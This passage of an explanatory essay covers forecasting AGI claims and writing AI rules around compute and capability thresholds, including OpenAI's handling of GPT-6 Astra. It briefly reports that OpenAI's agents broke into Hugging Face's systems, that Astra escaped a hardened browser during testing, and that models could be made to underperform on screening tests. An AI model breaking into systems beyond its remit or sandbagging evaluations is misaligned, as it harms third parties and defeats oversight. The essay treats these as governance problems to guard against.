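(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 59%

If many of the forecasters switch to the strictest definition, the same three chances give:

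(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 35%

A newspaper could report that experts had lost confidence in AGI, when all they had done was use the word more strictly.

In practice the chances and the weights change at once. A year later all three chances have risen, but with the new weights the blended forecast appears to have fallen from 59% to 47%. Calculating the later forecast with the old weights separates the two effects. It gives about 70%, so the higher chances added about 11 points and the stricter definition took away about 23. Starting from the new weights gives slightly different figures (12 and 24), so anyone comparing forecasts over several years should use one set of weights throughout. Publishing the three chances separately is better still, since readers can then apply their own weights.

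Some forecasting questions depend on how a particular person uses the term "AGI." One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom's standard for AGI could change before 2030.

### A case where the sceptics were wrong

Readers who know how often people inflate labels may decide to discount every announcement, and in May 2026 they seemed to have good grounds. After Weil's claim collapsed, Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". On Christmas morning, two young enthusiasts announced an AI solution to Erdős Problem 333, but within hours another user found a solution that Erdős himself had published in 1977, according to Quanta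 Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The pair's next success, on Problem 728 in January, held up, but the problem was minor.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, for some fixed δ above zero, which is more than the conjecture allows.

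Suppose a sceptic gives the claim a 20% chance of being true and assigns the announcement a likelihood ratio of 1, because the same company had made a false claim seven months earlier. That is defensible, but staying at 20% would be a mistake, because the announcement came with a proof and with *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a paper by Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, outside mathematicians who had checked the proof. If such a group would endorse a correct proof with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.02, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 45. That should raise the estimate from 20% to 92%, and the proof was indeed correct.

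The sceptic could also have considered that the October claim failed because solutions were already in print. An earlier published solution was unlikely this time, since Noga Alon of Princeton thinks every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the reviewers included Bloom, who had exposed the earlier mistake.

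Accepting the proof doesn't settle how much it reveals about AI in general. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, then was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could more easily imagine a machine doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. In the formula, a machine without deep insight was more likely to find a counterexample than to prove the conjecture, which lowered the ratio for "AI has deep insight" without changing the ratio for "the proof is correct".

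Estimating how often AI succeeds requires counting its failures too. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't say in its announcement how many. That same month, Google DeepMind reported that its own system had solved 9 of 353 problems, or about 2.5%.

### What too much scepticism costs

The Brier score is one way to compare the two mistakes. It penalises a forecast by the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If a reader hears ten claims and three are true, giving every claim 95% results in a total penalty of 6.3. Giving every claim 5% results in a lower penalty of 2.7, nearly all of it from the three true claims. A reader who checks the claims and reaches 90% for the true ones and 10% for the false ones has a penalty of 0.1. If seven of the ten were true, giving every claim 5% would result in a penalty of 6.3.

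Some very good forecasters have incurred this penalty. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four AI tests, while experts assigned 24.6%.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a larger surprise. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that a few days before the proof, the central Metaculus estimate for when the question would be settled was 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many Metaculus forecasters don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. Even Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

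By then a forecaster had some reason to expect more from AI in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. He also observes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. A reader who was equally skeptical of both kinds of claim was ignoring useful evidence.

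One reply to such surprises is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify keeping the old forecast. Häggström quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts the point and adds that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected.

### If the numbers are guesses

The 0.6 probability that a company would make a false announcement is a guess, and critics can fairly object that the calculation makes such guesses look precise. If the starting estimate in the worked example could be anything from 10% to 30%, the announcement's ratio from 1 to 2, and the test's ratio from 3 to 15, the final estimate could be anything from 25% to 93%, so a forecaster who reports "72%" without that range is claiming too much.

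People who don't write numbers down are guessing too, but nobody can see which parts are guesses. If two people start at 5% and 50% and agree on both ratios in the example, they end at 36% and 91%. They then know they disagree about the starting estimate and can stop arguing about the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about experiments: people with different opinions of a hypothesis can often agree on how strongly it predicts the data.

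The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI work together to find questions, due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their beliefs most. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 208 times the sceptics'. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 7, would raise the sceptics' 0.12% only to about 6%.

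Written numbers also let forecasters check a sudden change of mind. In the week of the Riemann proof, the probability on a betting market that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) That jump implies a likelihood ratio of at least 19. Mowshowitz calls it an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% was too low. If he is right about that, part of the jump corrected the old estimate.

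Testers can replace some of the guesses with measurements. To estimate how often a weak system passes a held-out test, a tester can run the test on twenty older systems that are known to fall short and count the passes. If two pass, 0.1 is a reasonable estimate. If six pass, the estimate should be 0.3, which lowers the 72% in the example to 47%.

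## Writing rules and budgets that do not depend on a name

Forecasters can revise an estimate when new evidence arrives, but officials usually have to live with the wording of a law, contract or grant programme for years, while other people look for profitable ways to read it. Much depends on the rule's scope, which determines the systems it covers. Officials can define the scope by naming the technology, describing how it works, measuring the computing used to train it, or measuring what it can do.

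| Scope defined by | Who can game it | How it ages | What it costs to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label, such as "AGI" | Anyone who can pick another word | Badly, because meanings drift | Little if the law defines the word, otherwise a court case |
| Technique, such as hand-written rules | Engineers who can switch methods | Well, until the method changes | Little, for an inspector who can see the design |
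| Training compute | Developers who get more from less training | Within a few years | Little for the developer, a lot for outsiders |
| Demonstrated capability | Developers who train for the test or make a model underperform on it | The threshold can last, but the tasks need replacing | A lot, because every evaluation needs experts |

### Labels and techniques

A label works much better in law when it points to a definition. A January 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register (2025), states only that AI "has the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". The later "Super Intelligence" order kept that statute's broad definition, which covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new name therefore did not change the law's scope.

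The statutory definition has also remained applicable as AI has changed. It would have covered XCON, which in 1980 decided what parts a computer order needed, and it covers language models today. But it also covers film recommenders, which is acceptable for a duty that takes little work, such as listing the AI systems an agency uses, but not for a demanding one, such as outside testing.

Definitions based on technique age less predictably. Suppose a 1985 law had regulated "expert systems", defined as programs that apply rules written by people. It would have missed every neural network since, but would still cover routine business software. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, has a small gap of this kind. It applies only to models "trained on a broad data set", so it might not cover a general system that learned mostly by practising in simulations.

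CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* makes a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act. The Act began with a flexible definition of AI, then added separate rules for large models based on training compute. Those rules could lock in particular technologies and business models.

### Counting the operations used in training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's "systemic risk" class and gives its provider extra duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European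 Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, argues for counting the operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate the total before they start, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it rises with cost, so a rule based on it applies to the companies with the most resources. The study recommends using the count to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability.

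GPT-5 is hard to fit into any such count. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many tasks, including coding. New methods for the later stages of training let developers cut compute in the first stage roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of training a model falls from $202 million to $22 million.

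Epoch AI separately estimates that training GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Dividing that by nine gives about 7 × 10^24, so a model as good as GPT-4.5 could fall below the EU's threshold. This calculation is only illustrative and does not estimate GPT-5's training compute.

As companies spend more, a fixed compute threshold covers too many models. Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. As methods improve, the threshold also misses more of the capable models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years.

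Raising the threshold over time keeps a rule aimed at the leading companies but makes it worse at catching a fixed danger, which calls for lowering the threshold. An official therefore has to decide which of these purposes the rule is meant to serve.

Commercial interests also affect the choice of threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms. The Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

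The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's threshold nor the California-style one in President Biden's revoked order covered this computing, and recommends using training compute only as a first screen. The omission can matter a great deal. With no private reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored little more than half its best result on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, although its training was the same for both scores.

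Training compute is difficult to check from outside. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models that it estimated were trained with over 10^25 FLOP, but it rated only nine of those estimates "high-precision". It could not confidently rule out another 22 models. Its estimates of compute from test scores were off by an average factor of 2.2. Even developers can be unsure what to count. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include or exclude the compute used to train the large one.

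### Adding a capability test

The EU can put a small model in the systemic-risk class if it matches a larger one. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model also belongs in the class if evaluations show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the provider of a model above 10^25 operations can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the provider must show that a model poses no systemic risk or the Commission must show that it belongs in the class.

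Measurement is the weak point because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. The standard changes as those models improve, and officials need a way to compare models that excel at different things. One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. That would catch an efficient small model, but leaked answers and poorly designed tests would distort the combined score as well.

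California's law has no such route. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside it even if it matched GPT-6 Astra. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, starting by January 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The department must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, but they favour counting operations because nobody knows a model's abilities for certain before training it.

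The US government took a different approach in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes an order for classified tests of cyber capabilities, which would identify "covered frontier models" regardless of their size. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the tests, but it keeps the public from checking the results. Cooperation is voluntary, and the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

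### The threshold that slowed Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

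On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

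OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

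Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with its most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. The threshold and a separate two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training, including some of Astra's, both contributed to the delay. OpenAI had paused the training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved. The dates therefore don't show how much of the delay the threshold alone caused.

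TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the company's two descriptions of the model in one headline. The Critical rating led to stricter security, extra tests and limits on access. The talk of AGI had no formal consequence, because the Microsoft contract no longer had the clause that once gave it one. The Critical threshold worked better as a trigger because it described capabilities that testers could check.

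Its main weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, judged the results and decided that the safeguards were good enough, while it stood to earn money from the release. The threshold is also vague, since "many" systems could mean five or fifty. OpenAI did tighten security when it could not rule out the danger, more than three weeks before confirming it. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). These decisions are evidence that the company will accept some delay, but not that it judged the remaining risk correctly.

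SB 53 gives such policies some legal force. A frontier model developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework, comply with it and justify any material change within 30 days. But the developer chooses its own thresholds, so a cautious company can face heavier legal duties than a careless one. A regulator could correct this by setting minimum thresholds and appointing the testers.

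### Conditions for public money

Applicants adapt their wording to what a funder says it wants. Researchers removed "AI" from their proposals after the expert systems bust, and they can put it back just as easily. A funder can avoid funding proposals for their wording by describing the task and accepting any method. For example, a call for tools that find and fix flaws in hospital software would allow conventional software that might find the same flaws more cheaply, which a call for "AI for hospital security" would exclude.

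Paying in stages limits the loss when a project fails. DEC took a similar approach with R1, which began as a small version and had to pass a test on real orders before regular use. MD Anderson's project with IBM, by contrast, cost $62.1 million and did not produce a system in clinical use.

Suppose eight teams each ask for $5 million. Funding them all in full would cost $40 million. If the funder first gives each team $500,000, then gives another $4.5 million to each of the three that pass a test, it spends $17.5 million. The five that fail receive $2.5 million in total instead of $25 million.

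The funder should choose the tester, keep the tasks secret until the test, and require publication whatever the result. The grant should also deny the team the power to approve the report, which OpenAI had over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. American speech research set a precedent for common tests in the 1990s, when competing laboratories transcribed the same news broadcasts, which let a funder compare their error rates directly.

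Frequent tests favour methods that already work, which is a serious drawback. Neural networks would have failed many such tests in the decades before 2012. A funder can set aside a small share of the budget, perhaps 10%, for work that reviewers consider unfashionable, and judge it on whether the team learned something instead of setting a performance target. Dragon, the student project that Jelinek rated the best system in ARPA's speech programme, used statistical methods that most contractors did not. Jelinek favoured those methods himself, and one success doesn't establish the right percentage. Most projects funded this way will probably fail, which is a good reason to keep each grant small.

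### When a broad label is the better choice

Precise tests can make a law too narrow. A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, while a broad definition of AI can cover a system nobody foresaw. A broad definition is also easier to understand. A patient who learns that "AI" helped to read a scan knows roughly what that means, but few could use a count of operations.

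A broad label can also support action before good measurements exist, while officials who wait for a finished test may have no rule for several years. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in regulated products, were supposed to rely on technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of this, the EU postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

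These are good reasons to use a broad label for light duties such as keeping records, informing users and reporting accidents. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to start with transparency and build the evidence that later regulation will need. Expensive duties and bans need a narrower test, because a mistake about their scope does much more harm.

### Rewriting a clause about AGI

Here is an invented clause of the kind an official might write after reading about the "AGI era":

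"A developer that achieves AGI must notify the Agency immediately and may not release the system until the Agency is satisfied that it is safe."

A developer could avoid this clause by never using the word, or could use the word and argue that it meant something else. The Agency has no standard for "safe" and no deadline, so it could approve a dangerous system in a day or block a harmless one forever.

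To repair the clause, the official has to decide which danger "AGI" was standing in for. If it was attacks on computer systems, the clause could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. This clause applies to any computer system, whatever its name or method of training.
2. A developer must submit a system to the Agency's chosen tester before releasing it, or using it outside an isolated environment, if (a) its training used more than 10^25 operations, (b) it scores above 50% on the screening test in Schedule A, or (c) the Agency gives written reasons to suspect that it meets the threshold in paragraph 3.
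3. A system meets the threshold if it breaks into at least 3 of the 20 protected test networks in Schedule B without human help, for no more than $10,000 each. The tester must use the tools and settings that produce the best results.
4. The developer of a system that meets the threshold may release it, or use it outside an isolated environment, only after the tester confirms that its safeguards stop at least 99% of the attempts at misuse in Schedule C.
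5. The tester must report within 60 days. The Agency may extend this once, by 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. If no report arrives by then, the restriction ends.
6. The Agency must review every number and replace the test tasks at least once a year.

Renaming a system no longer affects whether the rule applies to it. Training compute determines only which systems need a test, and a small model that matches a larger one is covered because of its screening score. A developer could make its model do badly on the screening test, so the Agency can also demand an evaluation when it has other evidence. A film recommender would normally meet none of the three conditions.

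The tester uses the best settings because attackers would too, and because a model can become more capable when it has longer to reason. The cost limit excludes a system that succeeds only by spending far more than most attackers could afford. The deadline protects developers from an endless wait, but it could also let a dangerous system through if the Agency has too few experts. If the threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models than the testers can handle, the Agency can raise it at the yearly review without changing the capability threshold.

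The new clause is longer than the old one and covers less. It would not stop a system that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks. An official who also worried about biological weapons would need to write a second threshold with its own tests.
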